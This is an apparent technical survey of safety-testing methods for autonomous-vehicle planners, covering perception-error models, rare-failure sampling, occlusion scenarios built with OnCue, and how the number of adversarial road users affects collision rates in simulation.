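Deciding where to add errors is the difficult part. The adaptive method starts with the ordinary error model, runs 100 simulations, and uses the most dangerous ones to adjust the miss rate at each distance. After ten rounds, it had learned to add misses when braking became urgent, but not when the car in front was far away.

The test was a simple CARLA scenario. The ego vehicle followed another car at 70 km/h until that car stopped abruptly. The ego vehicle braked only if it detected an obstacle within ten metres, and a gap of less than two metres counted as a crash.

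| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% chance of a miss at every step | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% chance of a miss at every step | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The method in the second row caused the most crashes per run, but its estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one, because nearly all of its crashes involved misses to which the error model assigned almost no probability. The estimate still looked precise, since its standard error was less than a fifth of its value.

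The adaptive estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ could be many orders of magnitude too low. The error model makes an independent draw at every step, based only on features such as the car's distance and how much of it is hidden. These features predicted the detector's misses only moderately well, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections. Such conditions usually last for the whole approach, so they would cause misses in a row, as in the example of the unusual car. The model also cannot produce phantoms, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk from needless braking.

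### Finding failures in a commercial truck planner

Newer methods try to find many different failures instead of one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced DiFS, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The network generates sequences of perception errors, the simulator runs them, and the network trains on those that came closest to a collision. After several rounds, it produces varied harmful errors that are still fairly likely.

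Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended this to any starting position at a simulated junction. To learn the true range of failures, they also ran ordinary random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. In the hardest of four scenarios, 707 million runs produced 1,028 collisions. Training the diffusion model for that scenario took 16 hours on one graphics card. The collision rates are not realistic, because the team chose the noise level to get a reasonable number of failures, but they provide a benchmark for the method. This check would take too long with a slower simulator or a planner that fails less often.

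Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, were the first to try such methods on a commercial planner, which drives trucks for Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while random noise disturbed the truck's estimate of the car's position. The simple Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of runs with this noise, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 runs.

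Two guided searches, adaptive stress testing and DiFS, found crashes. Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learning program for causing collisions with likely errors, caused them in 94.6% of 300 runs. However, the failures it found were all similar, and they required much less likely noise than those DiFS found. DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The team classified four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. This may understate the planner's role, since a crash can become unavoidable because the truck reacted late. None of these figures is a crash rate, because both searches deliberately make harmful errors more common.

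Warner and colleagues assumed their noise model rather than measuring it. For a car 50 metres ahead, its standard deviation was two metres along the road. They describe it as an upper limit, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. That may not hold if the better sensors make errors that last. In their tests, noise was harmful only when it pushed the car's position to the left for some time, as a slightly rotated camera would. Like other tests with random noise, theirs included no phantoms or missed detections.

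### Checking an error model

All these results depend on how well the error model matches the real detector. A basic check is to compare the errors of the two on recordings that neither was trained on. The error model should also be trained on recordings that are new to the detector, because a detector makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on. Hanselmann and colleagues used one part of nuScenes to train the detectors, another to train EMPERROR and a third to test both.

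A comparison of errors can still miss the ones that matter to the planner, so the tester should also run the planner on both the real detector's object lists and the simulated ones. With BEVFormer as the detector, the planner's collision rate was 3.20% on the real detections and 3.36% with EMPERROR's typical errors. Its plans were on average 1.25 metres from the human driver's path with the real detections and 1.24 metres with EMPERROR. These averages are close, but they could be close even if the collisions happened in different scenes. A stricter check would count how often the planner fails in the same scenes with both.

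The timing of errors needs a separate check. A tester could compare how long real and modelled gaps in detection last, as the tests by Piazzoni and colleagues suggest, and do the same for phantoms. nuScenes labels are half a second apart, which is too coarse to measure a phantom that lasts 0.3 seconds, so the tester would need recordings with more frequent labels.

No held-out dataset is large enough to confirm the probability of a very rare error. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained their model on 37,498 labelled objects, too few to check whether an error pattern that the model predicts once in a trillion drives is that rare. A tester can at least search the detector's logs for shorter or milder versions of the same error. If the model predicts a half-second detection gap at close range once in a million approaches, but the logs contain five in ten thousand, its estimates for longer gaps are probably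 far too low.

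## Building tests with hidden road users

Between October 2023 and April 2024, Waymo reported three collisions in which a third vehicle had blocked its driverless vehicle's view of the other road user. A city bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist, and an SUV hid a car that was turning left. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, point out that Waymo assigned no blame in its reports and that neither side avoided the crash.

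To test a planner with a hidden road user, the tester has to control where the road user hides, when it becomes visible, and when it would reach the ego vehicle. The reaction window is the time from first visibility to expected contact.

### What the reaction window decides

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then decelerates at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

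10 × 0.3 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 11.3 m

If a pedestrian comes into view two seconds before the vehicle would hit them, the vehicle is 20 metres away and can stop with almost nine metres to spare. If the pedestrian appears half a second before, the vehicle is five metres away, and braking only cuts the impact speed to 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). The vehicle can stop in time only if the pedestrian appears at least about 1.1 seconds before it would hit them.

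To stop within five metres, the vehicle must be travelling at about 6 m/s or less when the pedestrian appears. At 10 m/s, braking alone takes 8.3 metres, so reacting faster would not be enough. Unless the vehicle can swerve, it has to slow down before it has seen anyone. Shortening the window from two seconds to half a second therefore changes the test from whether a planner reacts to whether it anticipates.

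The time when a pedestrian comes into view and the time when they reach the road are hard to set separately. A pedestrian who walks faster, for example, may also come into view earlier. The start of the window between these two times matters as well as its length. If both events happen one second late, the window stays the same length, but the surrounding traffic has moved on, and a lane that was free for a swerve may now have a car in it.

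### How OnCue builds a test

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, deal with this by working backwards from the collision. They insert a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, called the target, into scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and run the tests in MetaDrive. The software builds each test in five steps:

1. Drive a reference vehicle along the recorded route using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It responds to the recorded traffic but not to the target.
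2. Choose a point where the target's route crosses the reference vehicle's path. The contact time is when the reference vehicle gets there.
3. Subtract the desired reaction window, and find the first point on the target's route that the reference vehicle could see at that moment.
4. Find a hidden starting position from which the target could pass both points on time at a plausible speed.
5. Generate 64 possible movements with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Keep one that stays hidden for at least half a second and gives a window within 0.2 seconds of the one requested.

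These steps use a geometric rule for visibility. The software draws five lines from a sensor 2.3 metres above the ground to the target's centre and corners. The target is visible if at least one line is clear and no longer than 80 metres. The rule excludes brief glimpses by requiring the target to be visible in three frames in a row, at ten frames a second. The window starts at the first of these frames. A real detector might need to see more than one corner of a cyclist, so the usable window may be shorter than the calculated one.

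Both times came within 0.2 seconds of the request in 90.1% of the valid vehicle tests, 95.5% of the cyclist tests and 96.6% of the pedestrian tests. Most requests could not be turned into tests, because the recorded scene had nothing suitable to hide behind. Only 13% of vehicle requests and 23% of pedestrian requests had a usable starting position. Even so, 33,648 recordings yielded 13,572 vehicle tests. The team found only three usable conflicts with hidden road users when it ran the reference vehicle through the same recordings without inserting anyone.

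Ma and colleagues also adapted five existing generators of adversarial traffic to the task. OnCue produced the requested window in 92.8% of 2,624 vehicle requests, compared with 42.1% for the best of the others. This comparison favours OnCue because the other generators have no setting for these times and the team chose requests that OnCue had already completed. Across all 6,054 requests with a usable starting position, the rates were 40.2% for OnCue and 27.3% for the best of the others.

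The main weakness is that recorded traffic cannot move out of the way of a target added to the recording. In 45.7% of OnCue's vehicle tests in this comparison, the target also ran into another road user.

### Reactive and Anticipatory tests

A collision in one of these tests is informative only if the tester knows whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. OnCue checks this by trying up to 1,316 manoeuvres with the reference vehicle, such as braking at different strengths, swerving and returning, or changing lane. It simulates each one with realistic limits on steering and braking.

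The search starts the manoeuvres at two different moments. One is when the target comes into view. The other is when the target would have come into view if the objects hiding it had been transparent. The test then gets one of three labels:

- **Reactive:** at least one manoeuvre is safe after the target comes into view.
- **Anticipatory:** no manoeuvre is safe after that moment, but one is safe if it starts earlier.
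- **Unresolved:** the search finds no safe manoeuvre from either moment.

In the example above, the two-second window would make the test Reactive. The half-second window would make it Anticipatory if there was no room to swerve and the pedestrian would have been visible early enough without the van.

The search has an advantage over any planner because it uses everyone's future movements. A Reactive label therefore means that a safe manoeuvre existed, though a good driver might still have missed it. Even so, of 484 Reactive tests, 85% still had a safe manoeuvre when the response started 0.3 seconds late, and 78% when it started 0.5 seconds late.

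Anticipatory labels depend much more on how the reference vehicle approaches. When the team rebuilt the tests with the reference vehicle's desired speed cut by 20%, only 47% of Anticipatory cyclist tests and 80% of Anticipatory vehicle tests kept the label. Nearly all the rest became Reactive, because a slower vehicle needs less time to stop.

Each planner drives every test twice, once with the view blocked and once with the obstructing objects transparent but still solid. If a collision happens only when the view is blocked, the blocked view contributed to it. An earlier test generator, OCC-Gen, keeps only these cases. Ma and colleagues applied its rule to 515 OnCue tests using PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparisons, and 56 tests remained. But 35 of those were Reactive, meaning the reference vehicle could still have avoided the target after seeing it. The blocked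 view therefore doesn't fully explain those 35 collisions, because the planner's response was also at fault.

### How planners allow for what they cannot see

The simplest planners react only to road users in the object list and treat every unseen area as empty. Some lose track of a person who walks behind a van. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case where the end-to-end planner SparseDrive lost track of a road user behind another vehicle and planned a path through the spot that road user was about to reach. The paper's own system kept an estimate of the hidden road user and left more room. This kind of memory doesn't help with someone who was never visible, so tests should include both road users who disappear from view and those who have not yet been seen.

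Other planners assume that hidden agents are present, such as a pedestrian behind each parked van. How cautiously these planners drive depends on the positions and speeds they assign to the hidden agents.

A planner can also use reachable sets, which contain every position a hidden road user could occupy at a given time, within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. Every 0.2 seconds, the planner of Nyberg and colleagues looks for a new plan that still allows an emergency stop clear of all those positions. If it finds none, it carries out the stop it checked in the previous cycle, so a vehicle that starts with a safe stop available always has one.

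The team tested this on a simulated road with a crest that cut the view from 50 metres to 15. The ego vehicle had a target speed of 15 m/s and could brake at 5 m/s². With a 0.2-second delay, it would need 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within 15 metres, it would have to slow to about 11.3 m/s.

Three versions of the planner drove the road, with and without a stationary car beyond the crest. The first version ignored hidden traffic, kept close to its desired speed and could not stop in time for the car. The second version had a safety filter that could override its plan. It stopped just in time, but it braked hard even when the road was empty, then accelerated until the filter intervened again. The third version took the filter's limits into account when planning. It slowed down early and never needed an emergency intervention.

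A collision rate would not distinguish the second version from the third, so the tester also has to record speed and braking before the hidden car comes into view, and repeat the run without the car.

For their guarantee, Nyberg and colleagues assume that the planner detects everything in view, that hidden road users obey traffic rules, and that the reachable sets include everything those road users could do. In the crest test, they also assume that all traffic moves in the same direction. A tester can design one set of tests that meets these assumptions and another that breaks them. In the first set, a single collision would reveal a mistake in the method or the software. The second set, which could include a car coming the wrong way or a missed detection, would show how badly the planner fails when the guarantee no longer applies.

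Guaranteed avoidance can also be too strict, because a vehicle at a blind junction might never be able to move off. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, accept a small risk instead. Their controller estimates the probability of staying safe by simulating pedestrians who might emerge, and limits how fast that probability can fall:

expected change per step ≥ −η × (current probability − required probability)

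If the required probability is 0.99, the current one is 0.999 and η is 0.1, the next step may lower it to no less than 0.9981. The closer the vehicle gets to the limit, the less additional risk it can take. The estimate depends on how accurately the model predicts pedestrian behaviour, so a tester should vary that behaviour too.

### How five planners did

Ma and colleagues ran five planners through 644 closed-loop tests, of which 484 were Reactive, 145 Anticipatory and 15 Unresolved. Three of the planners used IDM. The basic version reacted only to visible traffic, the slow version aimed for 30% of normal speed, and the third also assumed that hidden agents were present. Another planner, LatentDriver, is a neural network that learned from recorded driving.

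The table gives the collision rate in the Anticipatory tests, first with the view blocked and then with transparent obstructions. The last two columns give the median distance covered in four seconds without the target.

| Planner | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle | Distance, pedestrian scenes | Distance, vehicle scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic IDM | 100% → 7.2% | 100% → 26.8% | 100% → 3.7% | 40.9 m | 62.7 m |
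| Slow IDM | 11.6% → 3.1% | 21.2% → 14.4% | 11.1% → 2.3% | 23.9 m | 36.7 m |
| IDM with assumed hidden agents | 23.7% → 7.2% | 32.6% → 26.8% | 16.0% → 3.7% | 17.1 m | 49.3 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% → 53.5% | 87.9% → 61.8% | 69.4% → 44.7% | 41.1 m | 60.8 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% → 73.9% | 79.2% → 79.2% | 90.3% → 90.3% | 45.6 m | 63.7 m |

The 100% rates for basic IDM are expected because it drives much like the reference vehicle, and a test is Anticipatory only if the reference vehicle could not escape after seeing the target. The large drop with transparent obstructions confirms that the blocked view was the main problem.

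PDM-Closed still crashed in about half the tests even when it could see the target early, so better visibility would solve only part of its problem. LatentDriver's results did not change, probably because it only takes in road users within an area 80 metres long and 20 metres wide around the vehicle. A target could be visible and still be missing from its input. A tester should therefore log when the target enters the planner's input as well as when it becomes visible.

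Assuming hidden agents did not clearly work better than driving slowly everywhere. In the pedestrian and cyclist scenes, slow IDM had fewer collisions and covered more ground than the planner with assumed agents. Only in the vehicle scenes did the assumed agents allow more progress, with 13 metres more than slow IDM but also about five more collisions per 100 tests. This is one simple version of the idea, and placing the agents better might improve the results.

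Even the low collision rates do not necessarily show that the planners responded safely. Ma and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the encounter took place as planned and the ego vehicle got through it without hitting anyone or breaking a road or vehicle limit. In the pedestrian scenes, slow IDM succeeded in only 6.1% of runs and IDM with assumed hidden agents in 9.9%, so most of their collision-free runs did not meet this standard.

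### Longer windows and late arrivals

Ma and colleagues built 291 situations with reaction windows of one, two and three seconds to measure the effect of window length. They kept the scene, the contact point and the contact time fixed and changed only the target's movement.

When the window lengthened from one second to three, PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, while LatentDriver's rose from 66% to 82%. LatentDriver seems to have avoided some collisions in the one-second tests by driving fast enough to pass before the cyclist arrived. In the 29 situations where it avoided a collision at one second but crashed at three, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference vehicle. It also braked hard less often with the longer window.

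A short window also makes the target move faster, because it has less time to get from where it appears to the point of contact. The results therefore combine the effects of time and target speed.

The targets in these 291 situations followed a fixed timetable, so a slow planner could arrive after the danger had passed. Slow IDM arrived too late in every run with a blocked view, which left nothing to compare. A standing target can instead wait until the ego vehicle approaches. In 32 Anticipatory tests with a standing cyclist, slow IDM had two collisions on the fixed timetable and seven when the cyclist waited. Waiting targets are fairer for comparing planners that drive at different speeds, but fixed timetables make it easier to isolate the effect of visibility.

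### The cost of caution

The safe manoeuvres that OnCue finds can also serve as training examples. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of LatentDriver on a mixture of these and ordinary recordings, and another on recordings alone. In the Reactive tests, the extra examples cut the rate of collisions with the target from 78.4% to 23.7%. Without a target, however, the copy trained on the mixture covered 58.4 metres in eight seconds, compared with 71.1 metres for the other.

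Part of the improvement came from driving more slowly. When the team slowed the other copy until it covered the same distance, that alone produced 57% of the reduction in collisions. The remaining 43% must have come from better-timed responses.

The cautious planner also led to more rear-end collisions. In 148 encounters from real recordings, the share with a collision rose from 3.4% to 23.4%, mostly because replayed cars drove into the back of the slowing ego vehicle. When the team let the following cars brake, the rate fell to 4.1% with a 0.1-second delay and 6.1% with a one-second delay. A second planner, PlanT, still had collisions in 11.3% of encounters with the longer delay, compared with 1.4% for the copy trained only on recordings. PlanT sometimes braked harder than the following cars could.

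### The same scene without the pedestrian

A control scene with no hidden road user measures unnecessary caution directly. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) placed a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it in street scenes rebuilt from nuScenes recordings. They also made a copy of each scene without the pedestrian, which shows whether the planner gets past an ordinary parked vehicle. OnCue's paired runs isolate the effect of visibility instead, because they keep the danger and change the view.

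The team set the difficulty by choosing the time to collision when the pedestrian first appears, then working back to when the pedestrian has to start walking. The calculation assumes that the ego vehicle has already slowed to 4 m/s, takes half a second to react and stops one metre short. For a time to collision of d seconds, the required braking is

8 / (4d − 3) m/s²

The hardest tests use 1.1 seconds and require braking at 5.7 m/s², while the easiest use two seconds and require 1.6 m/s². A vehicle that slows in advance can pass all of them.

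The planners were end-to-end networks, two of which, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, build on models that process both images and language. After each round of training, the team generated more examples of the timings at which the planner still failed. The open-loop results show why the control scenes matter:

| Planner | Plans without a collision, pedestrian present | Needless braking, no pedestrian | Progress, no pedestrian |
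|---|---|---|---|
| LAW, before training | 96.7% | 100% | 11% |
| LAW, after five rounds | 79.1% | 0.6% | 87% |
| ReCogDrive, before training | 39.0% | 0.1% | 88% |
| ReCogDrive, after three rounds | 75.1% | 0.3% | 67% |
| ReCogDrive, trained without control scenes | 94.4% | 5.0% | 22% |

The untrained LAW did best on collisions of any planner in the table, but it hardly moved. When ReCogDrive was trained without the control scenes, it also planned far fewer collisions, but made a third of the progress past an empty van.

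The needless-braking rate of 5% makes that last planner look better than it was. The measure covers only the first half-second of each plan, so a planner that intends to stop a little later can pass. A planner is less likely to score well by accident on progress over the whole plan. Both measures also use an expert driver that slows to 4 m/s for the parked vehicle in every scene, so that much caution counts as correct, though it may be excessive on a street lined with parked vans.

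Most of the improvement came from slowing down in advance. After five rounds, ReCogDrive slowed sufficiently before the parked vehicle in 63% of plans, up from 30%. The share of cases in which it braked noticeably harder once the pedestrian appeared rose from 4.5% to only 18.5%. A planner like this might still do badly when the pedestrian comes from somewhere it has not learned to slow down for.

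Better open-loop results did not always lead to better closed-loop results. AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans rose from 26% to 58% in open loop, but its closed-loop collision rate also rose, from 36% to 75%. Two rounds of closed-loop training reduced that collision rate to 12%.

Luo and colleagues also tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The untrained version passed safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four and the closed-loop version in two. When the dummy appeared, the open-loop version was travelling at 2.9 m/s and the untrained version at 4.0 m/s, which left the open-loop version 3.6 seconds instead of 1.9. That fits the simulation, but with five trials each, a gap as large as four safe passes to one would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

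### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

A tester can also search the unseen areas for the hidden vehicle that would cause the most trouble. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) first rule out vehicles that could not be there. If any car now in a hidden position would have been in full view a second ago, and the planner saw none, it is right to treat that position as empty.

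The method traces possible movements backwards from each hidden position and discards those that pass through an area the ego vehicle had already seen was clear. In eight Waymo scenes, extending the memory from one frame to 20 reduced the number of possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians by 18% on average. The reduction varied from 5% to 35% because some obstructions blocked the same area throughout.

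The search then looks for legal paths from the remaining positions along which a hidden vehicle would hit the ego vehicle on its current course. For each path, it finds the ego vehicle's best response and scores it on progress and comfort, ranking any collision below every safe response. It selects the hidden vehicle that leaves the ego vehicle with the worst score, updates the ego vehicle's plan and repeats the process.

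In six of the eight scenes, the search found a vehicle that would have hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle had kept to its original course, but every collision was avoidable. The best responses scored between 85 and 96 out of 100. In the other two scenes, the search found no such vehicle. Tan and colleagues do not treat this as proof that none exists, because the search tries a limited number of paths.

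"Avoidable" is also a weaker claim here than in a Reactive test, because the search chooses the ego vehicle's response with the hidden vehicle's whole path known. The paper describes no rule that delays the response until that vehicle is visible, so some of the six cases might be Anticipatory in OnCue's terms. A tester could settle this by running OnCue's check on each path, then testing the real planner in the scene with its view blocked. Both methods add one hidden road user at a time, and finding a manoeuvre that avoids them all becomes harder when there are several.

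## Varying the number of adversarial objects

A planner that copes with one jaywalker may fail when there are two, so some tests vary how many objects they add to a scene. The objects can be phantoms, ordinary background vehicles, or adversaries, which are road users that software steers towards a collision with the ego vehicle. Papers sometimes report a single number without making clear which kind it counts, although each has a different effect:

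| Added objects | Can the ego vehicle hit them? | Do they aim for the ego vehicle? | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantoms | No | No | More false reasons to brake or swerve |
| Adversaries | Yes | Yes | Threats from more directions and fewer ways out |
| Background vehicles | Yes | No | Fuller lanes and smaller gaps |

### Building a graded test set

To measure the effect of number alone, a tester has to keep everything else the same. A nested test set does this by making each level contain every object from the level below:

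1. Choose the base scenes, and save the starting positions and random seeds of each.
2. For each scene, draw up an ordered list of eight objects, with a class, position, speed and timing for each.
3. Run the scene with none of these objects, then with the first one, two, four and eight.
4. Repeat with the objects in a different order.
5. Plot the failure rate at each level.

Each object needs its own random seed. If everything shares one seed, adding a third object uses up random numbers that would otherwise have gone to the traffic, so the other cars behave differently too.

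Nesting makes failures easier to explain. If a planner passes with two objects and fails with four, adding the third and fourth must have caused the failure. The tester can then remove the original two to see whether the new objects cause the failure on their own or only in combination with them.

A single average over all levels would hide where a planner starts to fail. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, graded the aggressiveness of one adversary instead of the number of adversaries, but their results illustrate the point well. They tested a rule-based planner and two networks trained by trial and error, PPO and RecurrentPPO, in a modified version of highway-env. The share of runs with a collision was:

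| Planner | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% | 45% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% | 48% |
| RecurrentPPO | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% | 56% |

The averages are fairly close, but RecurrentPPO crashed in 30% of runs at the lowest level, where the other planners hardly ever crashed. At levels 4 and 5, every planner crashed almost every time, so those levels are not useful for comparing planners.

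The collision curve doesn't show how often a planner completes its runs. At level 2, PPO never crashed, but it completed only 46% of its runs. The rise in collisions after level 2 may also come partly from a change in how the adversary was trained. Guo and colleagues penalised it for collisions at levels 1 and 2 and rewarded it for them from level 3 upwards.

### More objects, more chances to be in the way

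Suppose a tester scatters objects at random, and each has a 10% chance of landing in the ego vehicle's path. The chance that at least one of n objects does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If the planner fails to deal with one in five of the objects in its path, however many there are, its failure rate is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Objects added | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is in the path | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
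| Failure rate | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 14.9% |

The failure rate rises more than sevenfold, even though the planner handles each threat equally well. A tester who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that clutter impairs the planner.

The remedy is to vary the number of objects and their placement separately. The tester can keep one object in the path and raise the total from one to eight by adding objects outside it. Any increase in failures then comes from the extra objects. In another set of runs, the tester keeps the total at eight and raises the number in the path from zero to one, two and four.

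The "path" should be the one the ego vehicle takes when no objects are present, because the planner may change its route once they appear. A moving object counts as in the path only if it is there when the ego vehicle arrives.

The formula also helps interpret results from randomly scattered objects. If the failure rate is 2% with one object, the formula predicts about 15% with eight. If the measured rate is 30%, the objects probably make each other harder to handle. If it is 8%, the planner may be slowing down for one object and gaining time to deal with the rest.

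Sorting objects into those in the path and those outside it is still rather crude. In the junction tests of Nascimento and colleagues, the effect of an error depended heavily on which crossing car it involved. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) presents a method for judging perception errors by their effect on planning, and gives an example with phantoms on both sides of the path. The ego vehicle's behaviour hardly changed, because the two phantoms kept it going straight, but the planner's internal cost for driving close to objects changed considerably. If a real obstacle had appeared ahead, the planner might have rejected a safe swerve. Objects beside the path therefore need their own category, especially in tests that may require a swerve.

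### Phantoms by number

Studies that raise the number of phantoms step by step are hard to find. Bühler and colleagues instead set the probability that a phantom is created in each frame. If that probability is 10% and each phantom lasts two or three frames, two or more phantoms would be present at once in only about 1–3% of frames. They also left out CARLA's dense-traffic setting, partly because it led to pedestrian collisions that the planner could not avoid.

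A nested test set would also work for phantoms, as long as each phantom lasts long enough to pass the vehicle's filter. The tester also has to decide whether eight phantoms should appear at once or in succession, because a planner might stop if they appear together but brake repeatedly if they appear one after another.

The type of object may matter more than the number. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner for CARLA that takes a list of objects as input, which makes it easy to add, move or remove objects and see how the plan changes. The planner is strong by the usual measures, completing 84% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

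In one experiment, the team edited a construction site with a warning sign and a row of cones. When they moved the site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the cones but left the sign in the lane, the planner planned a path straight into the sign. The team attributes this to the training data, in which obstacles vary little. A few phantom cones at the roadside could therefore make this planner swerve, while eight phantom signs might have no effect.

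A flat curve can also be a bad result. In four other scenes, the ego vehicle should have waited behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic. The team turned the vehicle towards the other lane, as if it had already begun to overtake. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the oncoming cars. The expert driver in the training data turned out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat its own angle as a sign that it could go. Adding more oncoming cars might have made no difference, because the planner was already ignoring those present.

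Some added objects never reach the planner. PlanT 2.0 leaves stationary pedestrians out of its input, so a test with eight phantom pedestrians standing in the road would have no effect on it. Other planners read only a fixed number of nearby vehicles, as in highway-env. If a planner reads the nearest five and the tester adds four phantoms closer than any real car, only one real car remains in the input, so the phantom test also becomes a test of missed detections.

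A longer list can also slow the planner. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the computation in their type of network grows with the square of the number of objects, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the computation. Many simulators wait for the planner to finish before moving the traffic, which hides the delay. The tester should therefore record the planning time at each level, along with the number of added objects that reach the planner.

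### One adversary or two

Adversarial World Modeling, the method in *World Models as Adversaries*, allows at most two adversaries at a time. It starts with a network that predicts how traffic moves, and adds a label that can switch any vehicle from ordinary driver to adversary. For each scene, the software:

1. Simulates ordinary traffic and shortlists vehicles that could plausibly threaten the ego vehicle.
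2. Chooses one as the main adversary.
3. Finds the most promising partner for it.
4. Adds the partner only if it is likely enough to make the planner's result worse.

During training, the software also reruns each scene with one adversary switched back to an ordinary driver. The change in the planner's result measures how much that adversary contributed. A tester could use the same comparison to check whether a failure required both adversaries.

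Adding a second adversary made the result worse in only 34% of scenes. The table shows how Plan-R1, a learned planner, scored on nuPlan's Test14-hard scenes, and how far, on average, the simulated traffic strayed from the recorded movements.

| Adversaries | Planner's score | Distance from recorded movements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 1.04 m |
| One | 74.4 | 1.38 m |
| One, plus a second if it is likely to add harm | 71.7 | 1.55 m |
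| Two whenever possible | 69.6 | 2.35 m |

One adversary lowered the score by 1.5 points and two lowered it by 6.3, so the second adversary seems to lower it more than the first. But the forced pairs also moved much less like recorded traffic, so some of the extra drop may come from their odd driving rather than their number.

The third row is hard to place on a curve because the method selected an average of 1.34 adversaries per scene, but about 1.92 were active in the closed-loop runs that produced the score. Feasibility checks also replaced about half of the proposed traffic movements with ordinary ones, compared with 6% in normal traffic. The number of active adversaries may therefore differ from the number a tester allows, and an active adversary may spend much of its time driving normally.

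Across seven planners, the average score fell from 70.2 to 67.5 when the adversaries were present, mainly because the planners made less progress and came closer to collisions. The collision part of the score changed little, and it improved slightly for PDM-Closed and PlanTF.

The team then trained Plan-R1 against the adversaries. Its score on Test14-hard rose from 77.5 to 80.1 with replayed traffic and from 77.2 to 78.5 with reactive traffic. On the full InterPlan benchmark, its score rose from 56.6 to 58.7, still far below PDM-Closed's 69.6.

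In the team's own set of 80 jaywalking tests, the score rose from 34.9 to 40.7. Scores rose by about eight points or more in the tests with a close jaywalker on a straight road, but by only 0.9, from 25.2 to 26.1, in those with two pedestrians in succession. This is weak evidence because there were only ten tests of each type, but it suggests that practice against two adversarial cars may not prepare a planner for two pedestrians.

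### Adding ordinary traffic

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a single adversary and added ordinary vehicles around it. The ego vehicle had to turn left across oncoming traffic in CARLA. The average collision rate was 0.89 with no added vehicles and 0.91 with either 30 or 50.

This is weak evidence that dense traffic makes little difference. The three planners tested were simple networks, and the worst already crashed in 99% of runs before the team added traffic. The planners received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, forward speed, turning speed, and whether there was a vehicle in front. Fifty extra cars could block the road, but the planners could detect them only through that last number.

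A density test would be more informative with more capable planners, such as the three in a separate test on 100 versions of the same left turn, because their crash rates have more room to rise. CARLA's built-in autopilot crashed in 11% of those runs, and two networks trained to imitate expert driving crashed in 15% and 16%. The tester should also report how many vehicles were near the ego vehicle, since 50 cars spread across a town may leave the junction almost empty.

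### When no manoeuvre would have helped

A collision points to a fault in the planner only if the test was solvable, meaning that at least one drivable manoeuvre would have avoided the collision. Adding adversarial objects makes a test less likely to be solvable because each one can block an escape route.

Suppose the ego vehicle can escape by braking, swerving left or swerving right, and each adversary has a 40% chance of blocking each of these, independently of the others. With n adversaries, the chance that all three are blocked is (1 − 0.6ⁿ)³. Suppose also that the planner crashes in 20% of solvable tests and in every unsolvable one:

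| Adversaries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tests | 6% | 26% | 66% | 95% |
| Collision rate | 25% | 41% | 73% | 96% |

The collision rate almost quadruples as the number of adversarial objects increases, but when a collision is avoidable, the planner does equally well however many there are. These figures are only an illustration, since real adversaries do not block escape routes independently of one another.

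One way to limit the problem is to stop adversaries from converging on the ego vehicle. *KING* (Hanselmann et al., 2022) steers only the closest adversary towards it, so adding adversaries gives the software more candidates to choose from but does not necessarily increase the threat. The training set also included only scenes that a rule-based expert with full knowledge of the traffic could drive through safely.

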